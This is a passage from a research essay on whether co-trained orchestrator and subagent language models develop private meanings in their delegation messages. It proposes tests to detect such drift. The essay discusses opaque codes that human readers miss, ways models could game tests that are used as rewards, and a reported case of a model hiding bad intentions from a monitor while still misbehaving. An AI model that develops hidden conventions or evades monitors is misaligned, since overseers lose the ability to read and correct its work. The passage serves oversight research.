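Today's orchestrators and subagents start with a language that both already know well, unlike the small networks in the earlier experiments. In the two-button game, a pair settles on English if the starting probability that the orchestrator asks for the right thing and the starting probability that the subagent does as it is told add up to more than 1. For a modern pair that starts at 80% and 90%, the sum is 1.7, so reward strengthens the English usage. To reach a reversed code, the pair would first have to do worse for a long stretch.

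Varied training tasks should also make it harder for the lead agent and its subagents to develop private meanings. WideSeek-R1 trained on a mixture of table-building tasks and ordinary questions, covering thousands of subjects. One example in the lead agent's prompt asks a subagent to "Find the top 10 individuals on the 2025 Forbes list from China". The agents can't easily agree on a private meaning for a name or list that comes up only once in training. An unusual reading that helped with lists of rich people would also have to do no harm on other subjects, such as national parks.

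The subagents' tools also help keep the messages to their ordinary English meaning. A search engine doesn't learn along with the two models, so the subagent must still turn its subtask into a query that would work for anyone else. In the picture game, by contrast, the receiver only had to pick one of two pictures, so any consistent signal would work.

And the published runs are short. A hundred and fifty steps may not be enough for a convention to form against such strong habits.

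### Why it might loosen anyway

These arguments work best against large changes, such as swapping the meanings of two common words. Smaller changes don't require the lead agent and subagent to perform worse first. If "look into" and "research" are equally natural, a lead agent could come to use one for quick searches and the other for thorough ones, and each step could improve the results slightly.

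Task variety protects some words from acquiring private meanings better than others. The names change from task to task, but "find", "verify", "list" and "compile" recur thousands of times. If private meanings form, they are most likely to attach to these recurring words, which a supervisor skims over to get to the names.

Sharing weights between the model that writes subtasks and the model that reads them could make shifts in meaning either less or more likely. The model that reads subtasks also has to read users' questions and web pages, and it would misread those if a word changed its meaning everywhere. But a language model can read a word differently in different settings, and a subagent's system prompt clearly marks the setting, so a change that helped only with subtasks could be limited to them. With shared weights, the writer and reader would also adjust in the same update rather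 than one after the other.

If messages stay in plain English during a short training run, that doesn't show they would in a longer one. In the translation game, agents trained with one method kept their English for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly lost it. When two copies of Claude described activations to each other, their writing got steadily worse during training, even with a KL penalty. A company that trains an orchestrator for much longer than a university group can afford may see changes that don't appear in the published experiments.

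Developers also have a practical incentive to train both models rather than freeze the subagent, because training both can produce higher scores. Hong and colleagues compared their co-trained pair with one whose subagent they froze for the second stage of training. The co-trained pair did better on all three benchmarks throughout that stage. This doesn't show that the two models developed private meanings, since the subagent could have become better at searching.

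Common words therefore seem unlikely to take on opposite meanings in these systems. It seems quite possible, though, that recurring phrases acquire small differences in meaning that only the models recognize, and none of the usual measurements would detect them.

### Whether freezing the subagents is enough

Even with a frozen subagent, the orchestrator can come to favour phrases that the subagent already reads oddly. Let $G(m,o)$ be the gap between the subagent's response to a message and a competent person's, measured as before on a scale from 0 to 1. The average gap in actual use is

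$$\bar G=\sum_{o,m}p(o)\,I(m\mid o)\,G(m,o).$$

Freezing the subagent holds $G$ constant, but the orchestrator's habits $I$ can still change. Suppose the orchestrator could use either of two phrases in some situation, one with a gap of 0.1 and the other with a gap of 0.6. If it uses the second phrase 10% of the time before training, the average gap is 0.15. If the second phrase happens to earn more reward and its share rises to 90%, the average gap rises to 0.55, even though the subagent has not changed.

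This can happen only if the subagent has quirks worth exploiting. Small receivers had many, as shown by the picture game, where gains made with the fixed listener carried over only partly to people. A large language model should have fewer quirks in how it interprets ordinary sentences, because it was trained on much more text. But an orchestrator can choose from far more sentences than a sender with 20 captions, and it needs only a few that work unusually well.

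Some frozen subagents also share part of their training with their orchestrator. In the clinical system, the supervisor and the subagents start from the same base model. Kimi's subagents run on saved versions from intermediate stages of training, so they probably share many habits with the orchestrator. Copies of a model can understand each other in ways that people don't, as GPT-4o's invented languages showed, and freezing one copy doesn't remove what they have in common.

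Changing the frozen subagent from time to time makes its quirks less useful to the orchestrator. Moonshot trained the Kimi orchestrator with small subagents first and larger ones later, mainly to save computing time. A phrase that worked only because of a quirk in the small model would have stopped working after the switch. Averaging over 30 receivers in the game with coloured shapes has a similar effect, although two sizes of subagent from one company may share many quirks.

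Liu and colleagues tested E3-Orch's trained orchestrator with sets of subagents not used in its training, and they report that its skill carried over. This is somewhat encouraging, because the new subagents should have done badly if the orchestrator's messages had relied heavily on the habits of the original ones. But the new subagents were also language models, so they may have differed from a human reader in the same ways as the originals when interpreting the messages. The test also scored only the final results.

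A subagent may also be frozen for only one round of training. Suppose a developer trains an orchestrator against frozen subagents, then uses the improved model for the subagents in the next round. The new subagents would keep any habits the model had learned as an orchestrator. Over many rounds, this would be a slow form of co-training, even though the subagents were frozen within each round.

In the strategy game, "swordman" came to produce spearmen because the receiver changed. Freezing the subagent prevents that, but a person may still misread the messages the orchestrator ends up sending. The size of the remaining problem depends on how closely the subagent followed plain English before it was frozen.

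### How much the words of an instruction matter

Researchers once had good reason to doubt that language models paid much attention to the content of instructions. Webson and Pavlick (2022), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, gave models a written instruction and a few labelled examples for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models learned about as quickly with many of the irrelevant or deliberately misleading instructions as with good ones. This held even for models with 175 billion parameters.

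The labelled examples help explain this result because they showed the models what to do, so the instruction added little. A subagent usually gets no examples with answers, and its developers have trained it much more heavily to follow requests than these models were. The finding is a warning about what can happen when a model can work out the task another way, but it doesn't describe today's subagents.

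More recent results suggest that current subagents do respond to what the orchestrator sends. Xu and colleagues tested the trained WideSeek-R1 model and the original Qwen3-4B, each as lead agent and as subagent. Starting with the original model in both roles, replacing only the lead agent with the trained model improved the share of correct table cells about as much as replacing only the subagents. The original model had never trained with this lead agent, so the improvement from replacing the lead agent can't depend on a convention that only the trained pair knew. The trained lead agent may have written better subtasks, started more subagents, or combined their results better.

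The best results came from using the trained model in both roles, which the researchers attribute to synergy. But the ranking would be the same if the model had learned to write subtasks and to search as two separate skills. If it had learned a private convention, the gain from using it in both roles would exceed the sum of the gains from using it in each role alone. Even a gain that large wouldn't prove a private convention, because clearer subtasks might also help a subagent more when it searches better.

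The fine-tuned orchestrator in AOrchestra provides similar evidence, with a similar limitation. It succeeded more often when it learned to delegate better, but it learned to choose instructions, context and tools together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the instructions.

None of these comparisons shows that a subagent reads an instruction as a person would. They compare total scores, and a subagent could do well on many tasks by picking up only the general subject of each request. Language-model subagents lack the kind of comparison that exposed the strategy command "OFFENSE", in which one word of the instruction changes and everything else stays the same.

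How much detail a subtask needs depends on what else the subagent sees. In WideSeek-R1, a subagent sees its own system prompt, its subtask and the results of its own searches, but not the user's question. If the subtask leaves out which parks to look up, the subagent has no other way to find out. In AOrchestra, the orchestrator decides what goes into the subagent's context, and it could include the whole question.

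A subagent that sees the question may not need the orchestrator's instruction. Given a question about a company's total revenue, it could work out that someone needs a new total and compute it correctly while ignoring whatever the orchestrator wrote.

Hiding the question makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. A subagent trained on thousands of financial subtasks might follow the same routine whenever it reads "2019 figures", regardless of the verb.

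If a subagent ignores the wording of its instructions, the reward does not consistently push the orchestrator to change that wording. The language prior would probably keep the instructions natural and sensible throughout training. The log would then be easy to read and the answers would be right, even though the instructions had no effect on the work.

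## How to test a system that has learned to delegate

When training raises a system's score, the subagent may have given ordinary phrases a new meaning, it may have stopped paying attention to its instructions, or both models may have become better at their jobs. This section proposes an experiment to tell these possibilities apart. The experiment combines published methods but has not itself been run.

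Watching the system at work isn't enough to test it, as *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated. The paper distinguishes positive signalling, in which a message is related to what its sender sees or does, from positive listening, in which a message changes what its receiver does. In its experiments, two agents exchanged messages and then each chose an action, and the two actions together determined the payoffs. The messages predicted the sender's next action, so the agents appeared to be announcing their plans.

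The researchers then trained new agents while replacing their messages with random ones before delivery. In the smallest game, the link between an agent's message and its own action measured 0.198 with this scrambling and 0.202 without it. The agents' original messages never arrived, so they couldn't have helped anyone. They still matched the agents' actions because each agent chose both from the same internal features. When the researchers gave each agent a separate network for messages, the link fell to 0.028.

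If a lead agent and a subagent both see the user's question, the subagent's work could appear to follow the lead agent's instruction even if the instruction had no effect, because both would fit the question. To find out whether the instruction has any effect, testers have to change the messages and run the work again.

### Training one model in three ways

The group would start with a small open model, such as Qwen3-4B, which WideSeek-R1 was built on, and a stored collection of company accounts. They would ask questions whose answers a program can check. The subagent would have tools for searching, opening a page and adding up figures, so the group could tell from its tool calls what kind of work it did. In the main version, the subagent would receive the instruction and any attached files but not the user's question.

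| Arm | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen receiver | Trains | Stays as the base model |
| Separate weights | Trains | Trains as a second copy |
| Shared weights | Trains | Is the same model as the sender |

All three arms would use the same questions, the same reward for a correct final answer, the same number of updates and the same KL penalty (or no penalty in any arm). Comparing the frozen arm with the separate arm would show what changes when the receiver can adapt. Comparing the separate arm with the shared arm would show whether using one set of weights keeps the language stable or lets it shift faster.

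Each arm needs at least three training runs with different random seeds, because Sullivan and Koller found that drift varies from run to run. Collecting more messages from a single run doesn't measure that variation.

The group should also save checkpoints often, especially early on, and test every checkpoint on the same held-out questions. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained models to reason in unhealthy ways and found that the warning signs appeared at different speeds. One sign was clearest at early checkpoints and then weakened. Training should continue well past the 150 steps used to train WideSeek-R1, since drift may appear only late.

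Testers must be able to use the log to return to any message, change it and continue the job from there. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, work out when such a rerun gives a fair answer. The log has to hold everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, memory and decisions about which agent acts. Random parts need not be logged if they can be drawn again from the same distribution. A live website that changes between runs breaks the condition, so the proposal uses stored documents. Zhang's survey comes with a machine-readable format for such replayable records.

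### Fluency as a control

The base model can score each message by the average log-probability of its tokens, since a total would penalise long messages. If the score drops during training, the English is deteriorating, and people's failure to understand it is weak evidence that familiar words have changed meaning.

A steady score rules out only that explanation, because the score doesn't depend on the receiver. Testers can also score their own edited messages to check whether awkward wording could explain a change in the subagent's behaviour.

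### Swapping the receiver

*Drawing with Strangers* (2026) describes cross-play as a standard way to evaluate how agents cooperate with partners from other training runs. *ConventionPlay* (2026) arranges the results in a matrix, where $X_{ij}$ is the expected reward when agent $i$ works with agent $j$. Jacob and colleagues tested part of such a matrix when they gave their receivers an unfamiliar sender, but that sender was also a weaker strategist. Testing every combination of trained and base models makes it possible to account for differences in skill.

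These success rates are invented:

| | Trained receiver | Base receiver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained sender | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Base sender | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

When a base receiver replaces the trained one, the trained sender's success rate falls by 0.16. But the trained receiver is also 0.10 better when the messages come from the base sender, which writes ordinary English. That part of the gap reflects a more able receiver. The rest is specific to the pair:

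$$(0.90-0.74)-(0.80-0.70)=0.06.$$

This remainder could come from a private use of words or from complementary skills. Suppose the trained sender has learned to assign harder subtasks, such as reconciling two sets of accounts, which the trained receiver can do and the base receiver can't. The base sender never assigns such work, so the trained receiver's skill at it doesn't show up in the second row. The pair would then have a remainder of 0.06 while using every word in its ordinary sense.

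Subtraction can also create a remainder by itself. If a job succeeds only when the sender splits it well and the receiver carries it out well, the two improvements multiply. In this example, multiplying predicts $0.74\times0.80/0.70\approx0.846$ for the trained pair and adding predicts 0.84, so this effect explains less than 0.01 of the remainder. The effect is larger for weak models. If the base pair succeeded 30% of the time and either replacement raised this to 50%, multiplying would predict 83% for the trained pair and adding 70%.

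The 0.10 may also include some change in how the receiver reads messages. A receiver that recomputes the total whenever someone mentions subsidiaries may get more questions right even with the base sender, if the job often requires recomputing. Its changed reading would then be counted as skill. The shift in the meaning of "swordman" in the strategy game may be an example.

It also helps to pair the sender from one training run with the receiver from another run in the same arm. The two models have had equal practice but have never worked together, so a drop in success is clearer evidence of a private convention. Some doubt would remain even without a drop, because both runs could have learned the same misreading if it was rewarded in both.

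### How many messages the tests need

In the picture game, the trained receiver found 96% of the pictures and people found 88%. A group that wanted to detect a difference of that size would need about

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

messages in each group. Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. For a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists, $z_\beta=0.84$. The result is

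$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.0384+0.1056)}{0.08^2}\approx177.$$

If people and the receiver respond to the same messages, fewer messages may be enough. In the best case, where people never succeed on a message that the receiver gets wrong, the test needs about 96.

Messages from the same job resemble one another, so the test needs more of them. WideSeek-R1's lead agent wrote about 14 subtasks per question. If outcomes within a question have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs $1+13\times0.1=2.3$ times as many messages, or about 410.

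The remainder in the two-by-two table is much harder to measure, because it is smaller and all four rates add noise. Detecting a remainder of 0.06 with the same power takes about 1,420 independent jobs in each cell, or nearly 5,700 in total. A group that ran 177 jobs per cell would usually miss it. Running thousands of jobs is practical with models but not with people, so the swap is better for screening many checkpoints, with the human test reserved for the few that look suspicious.

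### Giving the messages to people

Testers would give a person the message, the attached files and the list of tools, and let them choose what to do. Comparing the person's action with the subagent's would directly estimate the gap between $H$ and $E$, the person's and the subagent's probabilities of taking each action.

Comparing only success rates would be less informative, since a person may find the right page and then make an arithmetic error. The test should also give people the base sender's messages, because some mismatch probably exists at the start. Jones and colleagues found that people had trouble with GPT-5's descriptions even without joint training. The test should therefore measure whether the mismatch grows as training continues.

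Testing messages on people can also show that a sender has learned ordinary communication skills. When Vaduguru and colleagues trained a sender to describe tangrams to human readers, its messages became 29% shorter over a game while success rose by 27%. A private code between the sender and its receiver would probably not help human readers in this way.

The test should have people act on the message rather than predict how the model will use it, because people can be bad at predicting this. In Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, 80 people with university degrees read the steps models wrote while solving simple maths problems. For each of 50 passages, they picked which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change the next sentence. The researchers had found the answers by removing sentences and letting the model continue.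 People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

That failure may come partly from how arbitrary a model's next sentence can be. In one example, removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed the next sentence from a fact about the length of a sprint to a remark about what to work out first. Such a change may not affect the answer. When testing delegation, testers should therefore sort the subagent's behaviour into broad actions, such as opening the notes or adding up revenue, and ignore changes in how it describes them.

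### Rewriting a message without changing its meaning

If a subagent relies on exact wording, a faithful paraphrase should change what it does. Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a score for a model's reasoning. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites the reasoning at about the same length, and the researchers compare the probability of the original answer before and after:

$$\text{Para}=\frac{\ln p_{\text{para}}-\ln p_{\text{orig}}}{-(\ln p_{\text{para}}+\ln p_{\text{orig}})}.$$

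A score near 0 means the rewriting made little difference, and a score near −1 means it destroyed the answer. In a validation test, the score separated a normally trained model from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 examples per task in which a fixed codebook had replaced numbers and key terms with other words. Results were similar when a Gemini model did the rewriting.

Testers could compute the same score from the probability of the subagent's action instead of from an answer, but the result can mislead. A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 gives a score of −0.50, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.20 gives only −0.40. Ranking messages by this score would put a trivial change above a serious one, so testers should report the plain probabilities beside it.

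Paraphrasing also has to preserve the facts and the level of detail. For example, a rewrite that drops the word "audited" will change what a careful reader does. Two people could check a sample of the rewrites. The base receiver provides another check, because it should respond the same way to the original message and the paraphrase.

For longer instructions, testers could rewrite one part at a time. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) uses a prompt to paraphrase only the first half of a model's reasoning while keeping the formatting as close to the original as possible. If rewriting the first half of an instruction changes the action and rewriting the second half doesn't, the wording that affects the action is in the first half. A subagent might also treat a rewritten message differently because it seems out of character for the sender, so some test messages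 should contain harmless edits as controls.

The rewriting test misses meanings attached to an idea instead of a phrase. Suppose the subagent recomputes the total whenever a message concerns subsidiaries, however the sender words it. Every paraphrase would lead to the same wrong action, so the score would be 0. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) raises this problem for reasoning, since training could lead a model to store information in the meaning of a text while making that meaning a poor guide to the actual reasoning. The paper also says it is unclear how robust current models are to paraphrasing, though it cites Anthropic's system card for Mythos as a sign that training can make them robust to some forms.

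A good result on this test therefore rules out some codes, such as one in which "the 2019 figures" and "figures for 2019" mean different things, but it can't show that the subagent understands the request as a person would.

### Changing the meaning and predicting the result

A stronger test makes a small change that should matter. Lowe and colleagues proposed measuring how much a receiver's actions depend on the message within a single situation. In the notation used earlier, the influence in context $o$ is

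$$C(o)=\sum_{m,a}I(m\mid o)\,E(a\mid m,o)\,\ln\frac{E(a\mid m,o)}{\sum_{m'}I(m'\mid o)\,E(a\mid m',o)}.$$

The denominator is how often the receiver takes action $a$ across all messages the sender might send in that context. If the receiver ignores messages, the fraction is always 1 and $C(o)$ is 0. In Lowe and colleagues' games, 89% to 99.9% of test cases, depending on game size, were within 2% of the value for no effect.

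They also explain why the calculation has to be done within one context. A receiver may respond to the same message with different actions in different contexts, all of them sensible. Averaged over contexts, its actions can look unrelated to the message even though the message always affects what it does. The reverse happened in MicroRTS, where the "OFFENSE" command seemed effective but mostly wasn't.

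Influence doesn't measure whether the receiver understood the message correctly. Suppose the sender is equally likely to ask for the 2019 or the 2018 accounts. A subagent that always opens the accounts for the requested year has an influence of $\ln2\approx0.69$, and so does one that always opens those for the other year. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" on an agent, and this example shows why.

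Before each run, testers should write down what the edit to the message should change and what should stay the same. The next table lists the predictions for three possible subagents. The third subagent has files for 2019 attached and follows the same routine whatever the message contains.

| Message | Reads plain English | Has repurposed the phrase | Ignores messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Check whether the 2019 figures include subsidiaries" | Opens the 2019 notes | Recomputes the 2019 total | Recomputes the 2019 total |
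| The same with "2018" | Opens the 2018 notes | Recomputes the 2018 total | Recomputes the 2019 total |
| "Copy the auditor's name from the 2019 notes" | Opens the 2019 notes | Opens the 2019 notes | Recomputes the 2019 total |
| "Recompute the 2019 total" | Recomputes the 2019 total | Recomputes the 2019 total | Recomputes the 2019 total |

Changing the year exposes the subagent that ignores messages. The subagent that has repurposed the phrase switches to 2018 correctly, so this change doesn't expose it unless testers also record what kind of work it does. Testers need to change the suspect phrase itself. Here, the useful comparison is between the first and last messages, which describe different work in English but which the second subagent treats as the same request.

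This comparison could also settle where the remainder of 0.06 came from. Testers would take the trained sender's messages, replace the suspect phrase with a plain description of what the trained receiver does, such as "recompute the 2019 total", and give the new messages to the base receiver. If a private meaning caused the remainder, the base receiver's success should rise from 0.74 to about 0.80 while the trained receiver's stays at 0.90, leaving only the difference of 0.10 that skill explains. If the remainder came from harder subtasks, the new description wouldn't help the base receiver do them.

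Confirming a rise from 0.74 to 0.80 takes about 770 messages of each kind. Checking the receiving model's actions takes fewer. If the edit should change the type of work nine times in ten under the plain-English reading, but only one time in ten under the private reading, 20 well-chosen messages would easily distinguish the two.

Knowing which phrases to suspect is harder. Testers could look for recurring phrases that lead the trained and base receivers to do different kinds of work, then test those phrases on questions they had set aside. The second step is essential because testing 200 harmless phrases at the 5% level should produce about ten false alarms.

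Edits can fail for reasons unrelated to meaning. The 2018 accounts may be missing, or the attached files may make it obvious that "2018" is a mistake. A subagent that corrects the mistake could be reading the message as a person would. Testers should therefore also give a sample of the edited messages to human readers, and compare the subagent's actions with what those readers do rather than with what the testers expected.

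### Removing or replacing the message

If the subagent does the same work after its instruction is deleted, it didn't need the instruction. But a failure doesn't prove that the instruction carried useful information. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so a receiver may fail just because its message is missing. Liu and colleagues mention the same risk for models trained to reason in a fixed format.

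Chen and colleagues, who developed the C3 method mentioned earlier, have a more precise objection to deleting messages. They prove that deleting an agent's message shifts what later agents read, and that more reruns don't remove the resulting error. Deletion measures the value of having some message there, not the value of that particular one. C3 instead samples other messages the same sender might have written at that point and continues the job with each.

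Ranking alternative messages doesn't take many reruns. In a chain of two agents based on Qwen3-4B, four continuations per message ranked the alternatives almost as well as 16 did. The ranking based on four had a correlation of 0.69 with one based on 16, while two rankings based on 16 had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. The correlation was only 0.29 for a model trained to predict the value of messages.

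Alternative messages from the same sender may be too similar to show whether the subagent follows its instructions, so testers should also try an instruction from an unrelated job. If the subagent continues the original work instead, something other than the instruction is determining what it does.

The choice of test questions also matters. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which two models must each avoid an unsafe option that only their partner can identify. The partner has to pay for a query to identify it, and can then post a warning. An automatic method for improving prompts raised the team success of Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2% to 100%, while the model's use of queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

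The model no longer needed warnings because the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. Malenfant then changed the game but kept the improved prompts. Success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option was unrelated to visible value, and to 0% when the unsafe option had the lowest value. The models had almost stopped communicating in the original game, but their perfect score had hidden this.

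The accounting test could include pairs of jobs with the same attached files but different subtasks. One subtask is to find out whether the figures include subsidiaries, and the other is to calculate a new total. A receiving model that relies on the files alone can't get both right.

### Reading the results together

No single test separates all the possibilities, but the combinations differ.

| Test | Repurposed English | Ignored messages | Ordinary skill |
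|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency score | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Remainder after receiver swap | Usually above zero | Near zero | Zero, or above it if skills fit together |
| People given the same message | Do different work from the receiver | Match the receiver only when its routine happens to fit | Do the same kind of work as the receiver |
| Faithful rewriting | Changes the work if the meaning depends on wording | No change | No change |
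| Edit to the suspect words | Work changes, but not as English predicts | No change | Work changes as predicted |
| Message from an unrelated job | Work changes | No change | Receiver does the unrelated work |

Real systems will mix these patterns. A subagent may follow names and dates exactly, ignore the word "briefly", and interpret "verify" differently from its ordinary English meaning. Testers should therefore report results for each phrase and use an overall average only as a summary.

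The table also shows why tests borrowed from work on model reasoning aren't sufficient. Liu and colleagues consider reasoning healthy if performance drops when the reasoning is removed or replaced with irrelevant text, but not when it is paraphrased. A subagent that recomputes the total in response to any question about subsidiaries could pass all three tests. Only the human readers and the edits with predictions would expose it.

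### Subtasks that few people can judge

Many delegated subtasks need expert readers. If an auditor takes 15 minutes per message, reading 177 messages each from the trained and base senders takes about 89 hours, and a second auditor doubles that. The group can save time by having experts choose the next action from a list instead of completing the work. It can also use the swap and rewriting tests to choose which messages the experts see, as long as it includes some at random. Without the random ones, the group can judge how bad the suspicious messages are but can't estimate how common they are.

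Experts disagree with each other, and two or three of them can't show every competent reading of a message. A practical standard is whether the subagent agrees with an expert about as often as another expert does. If two experts choose the same action for 80% of the messages and the subagent matches an expert on 78%, there is little sign of a private meaning. If the subagent matched on only 55%, the messages would need a closer look.

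A non-expert can check the effects of some edits to the delegation message. For example, anyone can see from the tool record whether changing "2019" to "2018" led the subagent to open a different file, even without understanding the accounts. This works for dates, names and places to look, but not for technical verbs such as "reconcile" or "consolidate", whose meaning a non-expert can't check.

Other models could stand in for experts on the rest. Lazaridou and colleagues found that the frozen receiver's results in the picture game significantly predicted people's. The group could choose several frozen models from different companies, measure how well they match people on easy subtasks, and use them on the hard ones. However, the match may not hold on hard subtasks, and models that learned from similar text may share a misreading that an auditor would catch.

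### When a test score becomes a reward

A developer who has a good test will be tempted to train on it. Lowe and colleagues caution that measures of communication may be exploitable and recommend using several. A pair of models could exploit each of the tests here. Rewarding influence would strengthen a reversed code as much as plain English, since both have the same value of $C(o)$. Rewarding good results when messages are paraphrased would discourage codes based on wording but not those based on ideas. Rewarding correct responses to changed years would teach the subagent to attend to years, but the meanings of "check" and "verify" could still shift.

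Training against a monitor has gone wrong in a related setting. Liu and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in which penalising a model for stating bad intentions in its reasoning led it to hide them and keep misbehaving. They suggest using their own scores as an alarm during training, which puts no direct pressure on the model to improve them.

Malenfant's results are more encouraging. A method called CREDIT ran each job with and without the query, in pairs of games that looked identical but had different unsafe options. It favoured prompts under which the query made a difference. The resulting prompts kept five models using queries in all three versions of the game, though some of the open models still made poor use of what they learned. CREDIT changed only the prompts, which people can read, and it rewarded useful information rather than words used in their ordinary sense. Training a model's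 weights on a similar score could give a different result.

If developers train on one of these tests, they need others that never affect the reward. They could reserve the human readers, one family of receiver models and some types of edit for evaluation. Suppose that during training the subagent's score rises from 70% to 95% on instructions with a changed year, but stays at 70% on instructions with a changed verb. It has learned to respond to years, but the developers have no evidence that it reads the rest of the instruction any better.
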